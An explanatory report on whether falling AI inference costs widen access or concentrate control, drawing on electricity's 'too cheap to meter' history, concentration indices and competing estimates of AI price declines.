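# Do Falling Inference Costs Spread Access or Concentrate Control? Evidence from Energy, Computing and AI

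## What access and control mean when a price falls

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to get an output, such as an answer, a translation or a piece of software. Its cost has fallen quickly since 2023. Some people who follow the industry expect cheap inference to put capable AI within nearly everyone's reach. Others expect a handful of companies to control it, because building a leading model has become more expensive while running one has become cheaper. People had similar disputes about energy and computing, and their predictions turned out partly wrong.

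Falling inference costs could both spread access to AI and concentrate control over it, just as every house in a town can have clean water even if only one company sells it.

### Training, inference and the bill

Training produces an AI model from data, and inference is putting a question to that model. At BlackRock's Infrastructure Summit in Washington on 11 March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that in training a very large number of chips work through data for weeks or months, and that the result is "really just a file of numbers" (transcript in Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). He compared training to a person's first 22 years of life and education, and inference to the one second an adult takes to solve a physics problem.

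Companies usually charge for inference by the token, a short run of characters. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English; the ratio differs in other languages. Reasoning models also generate tokens that the user never sees while working towards an answer, so even a short reply can be expensive. A lower price per token therefore does not guarantee a lower price per task.

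Training is a fixed cost, so the company pays the same whether one person or a billion people use the model. Inference is mostly a marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. As a model produces more answers, training adds less to the average cost of each one. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) repeats *The Economist*'s estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost over $100 million. Suppose each answer then costs one cent to produce. The average cost per answer, including training, is about $100 over a million answers and two cents over ten billion.

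A company can sell above marginal cost and still well below full cost, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected to do in 2025. The research institute Epoch AI worked from press reports of the company's projections for that year, which were $4.5 billion of revenue, a gross margin of 40 per cent and $4.1 billion of spending on training. The margin implies inference costs of about $2.7 billion, or some 60 cents for each dollar of sales. Anthropic still expected to lose $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, because its projected expenses totalled about $9.7 billion.

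Fixed and marginal costs are harder to separate in practice than in a textbook. Altman told the summit that OpenAI has to commit to data centres long before they bring in revenue, so some of the cost of next year's inference is already fixed.

Price is what the seller charges for a unit, and total spending is price times quantity. If the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $1 while a small firm's monthly use grows from two million tokens to thirty million, the firm's bill rises from $20 to $30. Altman expects some customers to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars running a model on a single valuable problem. Epoch AI points out that a company cannot spread the cost of inference over its users as it does the cost of training, because each use adds to the total, although the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

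### Access and control

In this report, access covers who can use a capability, at what price, at what quality and on whose terms. Someone on the free version of a chatbot, with a weaker model and a daily limit, has a different kind of access from a bank that pays for the strongest model and a guaranteed service. Control is the power to set the price, to refuse or withdraw the service, and to decide what the product does. Access is about users, while control is usually about suppliers. Access can be wide or narrow and control can be concentrated or dispersed, and there are everyday goods in all four combinations.

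| | Few suppliers | Many suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide access** | Piped water | Bicycles |
| **Narrow access** | A patented medicine that most patients cannot afford | Private tutoring at rates most families cannot pay |

A fall in price tends to widen access to a good, but it does not determine whether control of that good is concentrated or dispersed. If the maker of a patented medicine halves its price, the medicine reaches more patients but still has only one maker.

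The number of suppliers is only a rough guide to control. A household cannot switch water companies, but a public regulator may share control by capping the price and forbidding the company to cut anyone off. Control also depends on whether users own what they use. A cyclist keeps the bicycle if its maker goes bankrupt, whereas a household loses its water when the company closes the valve. Someone who uses an AI model on its developer's computers depends on the developer, like the household, while someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published) and runs it at home is closer to the cyclist.

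### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the extent to which a market's largest firms hold it. Competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) sets out the method: square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give

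40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten firms with 10 per cent each give an index of 1,000, and a single firm with the whole market gives 10,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a leader with 40 per cent of sales can contribute more than half of the index.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal firms, so a market scoring 3,000 is about as concentrated as one with three and a third equal competitors. Mergers raise the score. When two of the ten equal firms combine, the index rises from 1,000 to 1,200, as in a worked example from the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. American agencies generally consider a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 highly concentrated.

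For AI, the answer depends heavily on how one defines the market. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that use of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, is spread over a dozen providers and scores near 1,150 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of inference prices, reports that the index for model providers fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. The two results must describe different markets, because OpenAI's 34 per cent share in the price study adds 1,156 to the index by itself, more than Akimitsu's total for all providers. The price study calls its latest figure moderately concentrated, which is correct under the older American threshold of 2,500 for high concentration but not under the current one of 1,800. By either measure, providers are less concentrated than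 at the start of 2023, when OpenAI had a 65 per cent share.

The suppliers behind the models are more concentrated. Akimitsu scores each layer, or stage in the supply chain, on the same scale. The makers of the fast memory that AI chips need score 4,174. Leading-edge lithography, which prints circuits on the most advanced chips, scores 10,000 because one company makes all the machines. A customer may have a dozen models to choose from, all of which may depend on that company.

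### Why a low price is weak evidence of competition

Competition pushes prices down, but a low price does not show that a market is competitive. Suppose one firm supplies a town with a service at a cost of $10 a unit. The town buys 5,000 units at a price of $15. Each $1 increase in the price reduces sales by 1,000 units, and each $1 cut raises them by 1,000, so the firm sells nothing at $20. The firm earns most by charging $15, halfway between its cost and $20. It makes $5 on each of 5,000 units, or $25,000.

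A new technique then cuts the cost to $1 a unit. The firm's most profitable price drops to $10.50, and sales nearly double to 9,500 units. Its margin also nearly doubles, to $9.50 a unit, and its profit rises to $90,250. Access has widened, because the townspeople pay less and more of them have the service, but they still have no other supplier. Competition from rivals would have pushed the price down towards $1, and the town would have bought about twice as much.

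Prices can also be low because a seller is using investors' money to gain market share. Anthropic's 2025 accounts are consistent with a company that covers the cost of each answer and relies on investors to pay for the rest. In a November 2024 talk, the economist Anton Korinek raised this possibility for the whole industry. According to Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, a summary of the talk, Korinek called the market fiercely competitive, with the price of GPT-4 down by more than 80 per cent in just over a year. But such early competition may mainly determine firms' market shares before one or two firms come to dominate, as happened in social media. Korinek thought the tendency towards dominance was weaker in AI, where a service gains less from each additional user.

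High concentration is also an unreliable sign of control. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market can grow concentrated because efficient firms win customers from worse ones. The gap between price and marginal cost is better evidence, as is how easily a dissatisfied buyer can leave.

### Two expectations for AI

Altman is the best-known proponent of the hopeful view. In the essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." He argued that as machines take over the building of data centres, the cost of intelligence should approach the cost of the electricity it consumes. He put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, or about 0.005 cents of electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour.

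At the Washington summit in March 2026, Altman again used the phrase "too cheap to meter", calling it "an old phrase from the energy industry that didn't quite work". (Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had applied it to electricity in 1954.) A few minutes later he described intelligence as "a utility like electricity or water" that people "buy" from companies like OpenAI "on a meter". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a seller would not need to measure people's use of something too cheap to meter. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* treated the second as a bleak prospect in which people could be unable to pay an intelligence bill.

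Altman argued for treating AI as a utility to avoid scarcity. If computing capacity falls short of demand, either the price climbs and AI goes to the rich, or some authority has to decide which uses deserve it. His remedy is "to just flood the market". This is a serious argument about access, though Altman has an interest in selling the product, and it leaves open who would own the utility.

In the 2025 essay, Altman wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, should be "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, and that fear of AI escaping human control could bring this about by persuading people to trade liberty for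 safety. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that a few weeks later Altman named the concentration of power as one of two dangers that could derail AI's progress. Altman still expects AI to set off the greatest boom in small businesses yet.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, gives the starkest version of the opposite expectation in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). Cotra starts from the observation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. If AI comes to do most AI research, progress would speed up and a lead of a few months would become an enormous gap in ability. Police, armies and rival firms might then have no defence against the leader's systems except those same systems. The leading company could also keep its best model to itself while older models went on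 getting cheaper for everyone else. Cotra's proposed remedies include requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally.

Economists make a milder argument for concentration that doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI capabilities. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe fierce competition among the leading developers today, but also economies of scale and scope that may concentrate the market later. They add that if AI becomes far more capable, a concentrated market could lead to an accumulation of power. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) expected a few companies to dominate decisions about how general-purpose AI is developed and deployed.

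One objection to Cotra is that a company seeking control would have to overcome its own government. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company account for about 8 of those percentage points, because a government can see such a company growing too strong and has the means to stop it. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The post admits that its numbers are largely gut feeling, but the objection does not depend on them, and it shifts the worry about control from companies to states.

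The disagreement between Altman and Cotra thus depends less on how cheap AI will get than on whether the best AI will be for sale and whether rivals will stay close behind the leader. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the economics, finds that some forces in AI now lower the barriers to new firms while others entrench large ones.

### From cost to outcome

Six factors determine how a lower cost of inference affects access and control. The first is whether sellers pass on the saving, which is best measured by the price of a fixed level of performance because models keep changing. The second is how much more buyers use, which determines whether their total spending rises or falls. Third, access depends on that price and on whether people have a connection, a device and a product in their own language. Fourth, fixed costs limit how many firms can survive at the lower price. Fifth, those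 firms may depend on whoever owns scarce inputs such as chips, data centres and electricity. The last factor is how long it takes for cheap or open models to match the abilities of the best ones. If this takes a few months, most people can soon use something close to the best. If it takes much longer, or the best models never go on sale, a very low price for everything else changes little about who is in control.

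## Why electricity never became too cheap to meter

The phrase Altman borrowed comes from a speech Lewis Strauss gave in New York on 16 September 1954, at the 20th anniversary of the National Association of Science Writers. Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of nuclear energy. The country's first commercial nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not send power to the grid until December 1957 (Terzic, 2018, *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*). Strauss told the science writers that their children would enjoy at home "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines, fast and safe travel by sea and air, and much longer lives.

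### Fission or fusion

Strauss did not name the source of this electricity, and people have argued since about whether he meant fission or fusion. Every commercial reactor runs on fission, which splits heavy atoms such as uranium. Fusion, which joins light atoms, has yet to power a commercial plant. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, made the fullest case that he meant fusion in 1980. Strauss championed a secret fusion programme called Project Sherwood, and the Forum argued that he left out the power source because he could not mention the project in public. In 2003 Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a later industry body, also said that Strauss had been talking about fusion, and complained that the quotation had plagued the industry.

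Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), examined the dispute in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found nothing in Strauss's papers at the Herbert Hoover Presidential Library to suggest that Strauss was alluding to fusion. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the civilian reactor programme, and the speech itself dealt with the discovery, products and economics of fission.

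Strauss's remarks a few days later are even harder to reconcile with the idea that he meant fusion. On the radio programme *Meet the Press*, reporters asked him about the quotation and about "commercial power from atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. Strauss replied that he expected his children and grandchildren to have power too cheap to meter, like water, and that the day might be "close at hand". But when he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he stressed that fusion was a very long-range prospect.

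Wellock concludes that Strauss was predicting cheap power from fission, but speaking only for himself. Strauss had told the science writers that a serious government body should not indulge in predictions, and that he would make some as a private person.

The electricity industry did not welcome the forecast. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, an Ohio utility, called it "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make it harder for utilities to explain their costs to customers.

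### What a household pays for

The Cleveland objection is that, arithmetically, a cheaper input can lower a product's price by no more than that input's share of the price. If fuel makes up a tenth of a bill, halving its cost cuts the bill by 5 per cent, and free fuel cuts it by 10 per cent.

American households paid an average of 17.30 cents a kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2025, according to *Factors affecting electricity prices* from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The average for all customers was 13.63 cents. These prices cover the cost of building, financing and running power plants and the grid, and at some utilities a return to shareholders.

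EIA's *Revenue and Expense Statistics for Major U.S. Investor-Owned Electric Utilities* gives the accounts needed to calculate the shares. In 2023 these utilities took in $343.7 billion from electricity.

| Where the money went, 2023 | $ billion | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for the companies' own plants | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Power bought from other generators | 67.9 | 19.8 |
| Other costs of producing power | 22.7 | 6.6 |
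| Operating the transmission and distribution networks | 22.1 | 6.4 |
| Maintenance of plants and networks | 21.6 | 6.3 |
| Depreciation of plants and networks | 44.7 | 13.0 |
| Billing, customer service and sales | 13.8 | 4.0 |
| Administration | 23.1 | 6.7 |
| Taxes and other expenses | 35.4 | 10.3 |
| Left over for lenders and shareholders | 56.1 | 16.3 |

A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and pays $173 would pay about $155 if fuel became free and the utility passed on the whole saving. This estimate excludes the fuel used to generate power the utility buys, whose price also covers the seller's plant and profit. Even in the unrealistic case that the utility got all its bought power for free as well, the household would still pay about $121, or 12.1 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even this overstates the fall, because the calculation uses average cost shares for all customers.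 Households pay more per kilowatt-hour than factories because power costs more to distribute to them, so fuel is a smaller share of their bills.

Strauss had nuclear power in mind, where free fuel would make less difference. Uranium fuel cost these utilities about 0.6 cents for each kilowatt-hour from their reactors in 2023. If the whole country ran on reactors and uranium were free, a household paying 17.3 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay about 16.7.

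The price that American power stations paid for natural gas fell by an average of 8.4 per cent a year from 2006 to 2016, or nearly 60 per cent in total, according to EIA's *Electricity prices reflect rising delivery costs, declining power production costs* (2017). Over the same decade the average retail price of electricity rose by 1.5 per cent a year, almost exactly in line with inflation. Cheaper gas reduced the cost of generation, but the cost of delivery rose from 2.2 to 3.2 cents a kilowatt-hour after inflation and roughly cancelled the saving. Utilities were replacing old equipment, putting in meters they could read remotely, and building lines to wind and solar farms.

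The same pattern holds over a longer period. EIA's *Grid infrastructure investments drive increase in utility spending over last two decades* (2024) reports that major utilities' spending on producing power fell by 24 per cent after inflation between 2003 and 2023, mainly because fuel became cheaper. Over the same period, their annual investment in distribution rose by 160 per cent and their total spending by 12 per cent. Customers would presumably have paid more without the cheaper fuel, but prices did not fall.

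Altman expects the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of electricity, but that also depends on all the other costs. Under its 2025 projections, Anthropic would have spent $7.0 billion against $4.5 billion of revenue even if inference had cost nothing.

### What happened to the cost of reactors

Strauss was roughly right about the cost of running reactors, but building them was the expensive part. American utilities spent 2.2 cents a kilowatt-hour on operating, maintaining and fuelling their reactors in 2023, about half what they spent on fossil-fuel steam plants.

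France had the most favourable conditions for cheap nuclear power, with centralised decisions, standard designs and stable regulation. It built 58 reactors between the early 1970s and 2000, and they came to supply nearly 80 per cent of its electricity. Even so, Grubler (2009) found in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* that the real cost of each kilowatt of capacity more than tripled between the first generation of reactors and the last. Average construction time doubled, from 63 months to 126. Planners had counted on larger reactors costing less per kilowatt, but more complex sites, longer schedules and repairs to new designs cancelled the expected savings. Operating costs stayed flat throughout.

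Researchers disagree about how far this pattern holds elsewhere. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors ever built. Earlier studies had covered 26 per cent of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010, nearly all of them in the United States and France. In the wider sample, costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose much less in many other countries, and fell in some countries and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

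Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected that conclusion. They had written some of the earlier studies, so they were also defending their own work. Their main objection is that Lovering and colleagues used the overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. Suppose two reactors each have an overnight cost of $6 billion, and their owners borrow at 8 per cent and spend evenly over the building period. If one takes five years to build and the other takes ten, the first will have cost about $7.3 billion by the time it opens and the second about $9.0 billion. The overnight cost is the same for both, so it leaves out the cost of delays, which have been common in the reactor programmes that researchers have studied in detail.

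The reply also disputes the choice of data. The French figures came from a government audit that, according to Koomey and colleagues, left out €10 billion of engineering and pre-opening costs and cut reported interest from €23 billion to €13 billion. The American figures included small demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s, whose falling costs reveal little about the much larger plants built later. Among modern-era reactors, overnight costs fell only in South Korea, where the figures came from the national utility and had no independent audit.

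Both sides accept that American costs climbed steeply, that no single cost trend holds across countries, and that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made American reactors more expensive. They disagree about how much the accident mattered. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40 per cent of American project cancellations came before it.

Overnight cost is a reasonable measure of whether engineers get better at building reactors, but it is the wrong one for predicting a customer's bill because it excludes interest, which somebody has to pay. The reply is therefore more convincing on the question Strauss raised.

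### A century of electricity prices

Strauss made his forecast after electricity had become steadily cheaper for six decades. In the 1890s a kilowatt-hour cost a city household around 20 cents, about what a labourer earned in an hour. The average household price was roughly 16 cents in 1902 (about $6 in 2025 money), about 6 cents in 1930 (a little over $1) and about 2 cents in 1970 (some 18 cents).

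Better power stations caused much of the fall in the cost of electricity. The earliest ones turned well under a tenth of the heat in their coal into electricity. Engineers built larger turbines and fed them hotter steam at higher pressure, and by the 1960s a typical station converted about a third. Growing demand also helped, because it spread the cost of plants and wires over more sales. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electric company, signed up streetcar lines and factories as daytime customers for machinery that lighting needed only in the evening.

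How much this matters depends on how the utility recovers its fixed costs. American regulators traditionally set the price from the average cost of producing and delivering power, as EIA's *Competitive Electricity Prices* (1998) explains. Suppose a household's share of the plants and wires costs $80 a month, and each kilowatt-hour costs another 4 cents to generate. If those costs stay the same, the average cost per kilowatt-hour is 12 cents when the household uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, 8 cents when it uses 2,000, and 20 cents when it uses 500.

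The long fall in the real price of electricity ended around 1970, and the price then rose. By 1982 households were paying about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 23 cents in 2025 money.

One reason is that steam plants had reached their practical limit of efficiency. Above a certain temperature and pressure, steam corrodes and cracks ordinary steel, and the alloys that withstand it cost more than the fuel they save. According to the EIA, American coal plants in 2023 used an average of 10,745 British thermal units (Btu) of heat to generate each kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is equivalent to 3,412 Btu, so the plants converted 32 per cent of the heat into electricity, no better than in the 1960s. Only a different design, the combined-cycle gas plant, which makes steam from the exhaust of a gas turbine, has done much better, at about 45 per cent.

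The oil embargo of 1973 and the Iranian revolution of 1979 also pushed up the price of oil, and other fuel prices followed. High inflation and interest rates then raised the cost of any plant that took years to build, which hit reactors hardest.

Demand also slowed just as utilities were building for rapid growth, so they had to recover the cost of the new plants from fewer sales than planned. France made the same mistake on a larger scale. Grubler records that in 1973 an official commission expected the country to use 750 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, but it used about 430 billion.

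Real prices eased after the early 1980s. Wiser, Barbose and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, found that the national average price, adjusted for inflation, was the same in 2024 as in 2019 and 8 per cent lower than in 2010. Prices outpaced inflation in 2025, and EIA expects households to pay 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026 and 18.7 in 2027. American households pay about the same real price as in 1970 but have higher incomes. Electricity took just under 1 per cent of personal income in 2024, at or near the lowest share since the series began in 1970.

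Wiser and colleagues also show that growth in demand can raise or lower electricity prices. Between 2019 and 2024, real prices generally fell in the states where demand grew most, because utilities spread fixed costs over more sales. That depended on spare capacity. In the region of PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, supply was short when new data centres added to demand. The data centres were one of several reasons that the price PJM's auction set for keeping generating capacity available jumped from $29 to $270 per megawatt-day, which in turn raised household prices.

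### When sellers stop metering

Strauss predicted that nobody would need to measure electricity use, not that electricity would be free. Terzic, a former utility regulator, argues on these grounds that Strauss may have been more right than wrong. Strauss's own comparison with water on *Meet the Press* supports this reading. New York homes had no water meters in 1954, and the water utility covered its costs with a flat periodic charge. Terzic assumes that fuel and other variable costs made up 4 to 5 per cent of the cost of nuclear generation, and that generation made up 40 per cent of a bill. These costs would then account for 1.6 to 2 per cent of the bill, about as much as Terzic supposes metering cost.

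Recent figures do not rule it out either. The utilities in the table above spent 1.9 per cent of their revenue on customer accounts, a category that covers meter reading, billing and debt collection, while uranium would make up about 3.5 per cent of the price a household pays in an all-nuclear system. But the argument leaves out capacity. A household with no meter has little reason to turn off the electric heating. If millions of households leave theirs on during a cold evening, the utility needs more power stations, which are expensive even if the fuel for each extra kilowatt-hour costs almost nothing.

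Flat fees suit services where an extra unit costs the seller little, most customers use similar amounts, and measuring and billing are expensive relative to the bill. Local telephone calls in the United States met these conditions, and phone companies commonly charged a fixed monthly fee for them while billing long-distance calls by the minute. The hours in a day limited how much anyone could talk, and as networks grew to carry far more than voice, mobile companies stopped counting minutes too.

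Internet access was a harder case, because a connected computer can keep using the network while unattended. America Online, then the largest American internet provider, replaced hourly charges with a flat $19.95 a month in December 1996. Customers stayed connected longer, others could not get through, and the company had to offer refunds. AT&T stopped selling unlimited mobile data to new smartphone customers in 2010, after finding that about 3 per cent of its smartphone customers generated some 40 per cent of the traffic. Many later plans sold as unlimited slow the connection once a customer passes a threshold, so the company still has to measure usage.

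A few heavy users can make a flat-rate plan lose money even when most customers are profitable. Suppose an AI company has 100 subscribers paying $20 a month. Ninety-five ask occasional questions and cost the company $6 each. The other five run agents, programs that work through long tasks on their own, and cost $400 each. The company takes in $2,000 and spends $2,570. It could break even by raising the price to $25.70, but light users would then have more reason to switch to a service that charges by the token, where they might pay little more than $6. If 47 of them left, the break-even price would rise to about $43, which would drive out more. Economists call this adverse selection, and it ends with only the heavy users left, each paying about what they cost.

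Sellers usually restrict flat-rate plans before heavy use makes them unprofitable. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* that in April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw, an agent tool made by another developer, under its flat-rate subscriptions and began billing that use by the token. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". A person typing questions, unlike an agent, can read only so many answers in a day, so a company can estimate the cost and sell that use for a flat fee, usually with a cap.

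AI's costs are also less suited to unmetered pricing than nuclear power's, because inference takes a far larger share of Anthropic's revenue than uranium takes of an electricity bill. Cheaper inference would narrow that gap if use stayed the same, but people may respond to a lower price by running more agents.

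## How fast AI inference is getting cheaper

Recent estimates of how fast AI inference is getting cheaper range from 7 per cent to more than 90 per cent a year. Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counts as the price.

How far AI inference prices have fallen depends on how the fall is measured. Suppose that in January the only model with a test score of 70 costs $10 per million tokens. In July it still costs $10, but a new model with the same score costs $4. A matched-model index, which follows each product's own price, shows no change. The lowest price for a score of 70 has fallen by 60 per cent, and the geometric mean price has fallen by 37 per cent, from $10 to $6.32. But if a task takes the old model one million tokens and the new one three million, it costs $10 with the old model and $12 with the new one, so the lowest cost of completing the task has not changed.

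### The price of a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the results for five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games such as chess. The cost of a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, equivalent to a 13-fold fall in a year.

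Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 a score of 75 per cent cost about 30 cents a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66 per cent a quarter (75-fold a year), slowing to 32 per cent a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors then erode.

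They also estimate that the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. These multiples make sense as ratios of logarithmic rates, and the table converts them into yearly price falls.

| Technology | Approximate fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
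| AI at fixed performance | 92% | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 47% | 13 months |
| Computing | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 5% | 15 years |

The electricity figure matches the fall in the real price that American households paid between 1902 and 1970, which also averaged 5 per cent a year. The comparison still makes AI look a little better than it should, because it compares five early years of one technology with a century of another. A kilowatt-hour was also the same product in 1970 as in 1902, whereas few people who use AI today would settle for the abilities of a 2023 model.

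Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall, of five to ten times a year. They collected the token prices that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had listed between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted the equation

log(price) = a + b × performance + c × time

to the models that offered the best performance for their price when they appeared. The coefficient c gives the rate at which the price changes while performance stays the same. On GPQA Diamond the price fell 5.3-fold a year, and on practice papers for the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, it fell 11.7-fold. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and the data are also consistent with no fall at all.

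The two studies differ less than their headline figures do. Epoch AI's 13-fold rate is well inside the 90 per cent interval for the mathematics test (5 to 26) and slightly above the interval for GPQA Diamond (2.4 to 11.5). Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell much faster for the strongest models, by 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. That estimate used the price per token and ignored the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and Epoch AI now considers it poor evidence.

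All these figures may overstate how fast prices have fallen for buyers who need reliable work on tasks the benchmarks don't cover. Developers make many cheap models by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so these buyers may have to pay for a larger model.

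### Why a broader index falls more slowly

Few buyers always use the cheapest model that can pass a given exam. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers to track prices across the whole market for text and code. Its matched-model index fell by only 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

Zhu's preferred measure is a hedonic index, a method that statisticians have long used for computers. It estimates how much more the market charges for a better product, and then how prices change when quality stays the same. For AI, quality has to come from test scores, so Zhu combined 64 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. The resulting index fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. In logarithms, the average posted price rose by 0.07 a year while improvements in the models were worth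 0.58, and

0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51,

which leaves about 60 per cent of the price after a year. An earlier version of the study gave a faster fall of 0.73, but Zhu traced the difference to a change of data source in August 2026 and withdrew it.

The two indices differ because sellers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. A matched-model index cannot include a new model until its second month, so it misses the change that comes with the model's release. Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026.

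The size of the fall also depends on the benchmarks. Developers may train models, deliberately or not, on questions that later appear in their tests. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs consistent with this. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated fall from 40 to 29 per cent a year, with an interval that included zero. With other corrections for error in the capability scores, the estimates were as high as 59 per cent. Contamination would also exaggerate Epoch AI's figures if cheap new models were trained on more of the questions than the older models they replace.

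Something that cost $100 would cost $60 a year later if prices fell by 40 per cent a year, but $8 if they fell by 92 per cent. Part of the gap arises because Zhu averages all listings, giving a rarely used model as much weight as a popular one. Weighting models by usage made the fall considerably steeper for 56 models with usage records from 2025. But even the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median of capability fell by only 37 per cent a year. Zhu's main index measures the price of a token, whereas Epoch AI measures the cost of answering a whole question, which also falls when models need fewer tokens.

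Zhu also tried to measure the cost per completed task but could not establish whether it had fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices. Zhu's result neither supports nor contradicts the 13-fold rate.

### The price of using the best model

The cost of a task has risen for anyone who always wants the strongest model available. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks grew between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Better scores came partly from larger models and longer reasoning. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Gundlach and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 as an extreme case. At its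 highest setting, it cost about $3,000 a task on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI.

The range is wide because each benchmark had only five to seven record holders. The tests also differ in how much of the progress came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond the record rose 48 per cent faster than cost-adjusted scores, but on the mathematics and software tests it rose only 12 to 14 per cent faster. On the mathematics test a model costing 10 cents could match the score a $1 model had reached about three months earlier.

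Costs can rise in this way even while the cost of a fixed level of performance falls five to ten times a year. Last year's best performance now costs much less than it did, while this year's best may cost much more than last year's did. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of the strongest models keeps rising, access to them could narrow to people and organisations with large budgets.

### What businesses pay

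Researchers use posted prices, but the price that matters to a business is the average it pays per token. That average rose and then fell in 2026.

Silicon Data, a market-data company, publishes an average price per million tokens, weighted towards popular models. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that this index had doubled since late 2025 and called it a doubling of spending. But the index measures average price, not spending, and it doubled because customers were buying more expensive tokens. According to Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, the index peaked at $2.07 in late May and had fallen 54 per cent, to below $1, by October. That was roughly its level a year earlier, even though the price of any fixed level of performance had dropped steeply, because customers had used much of the saving to buy better models.

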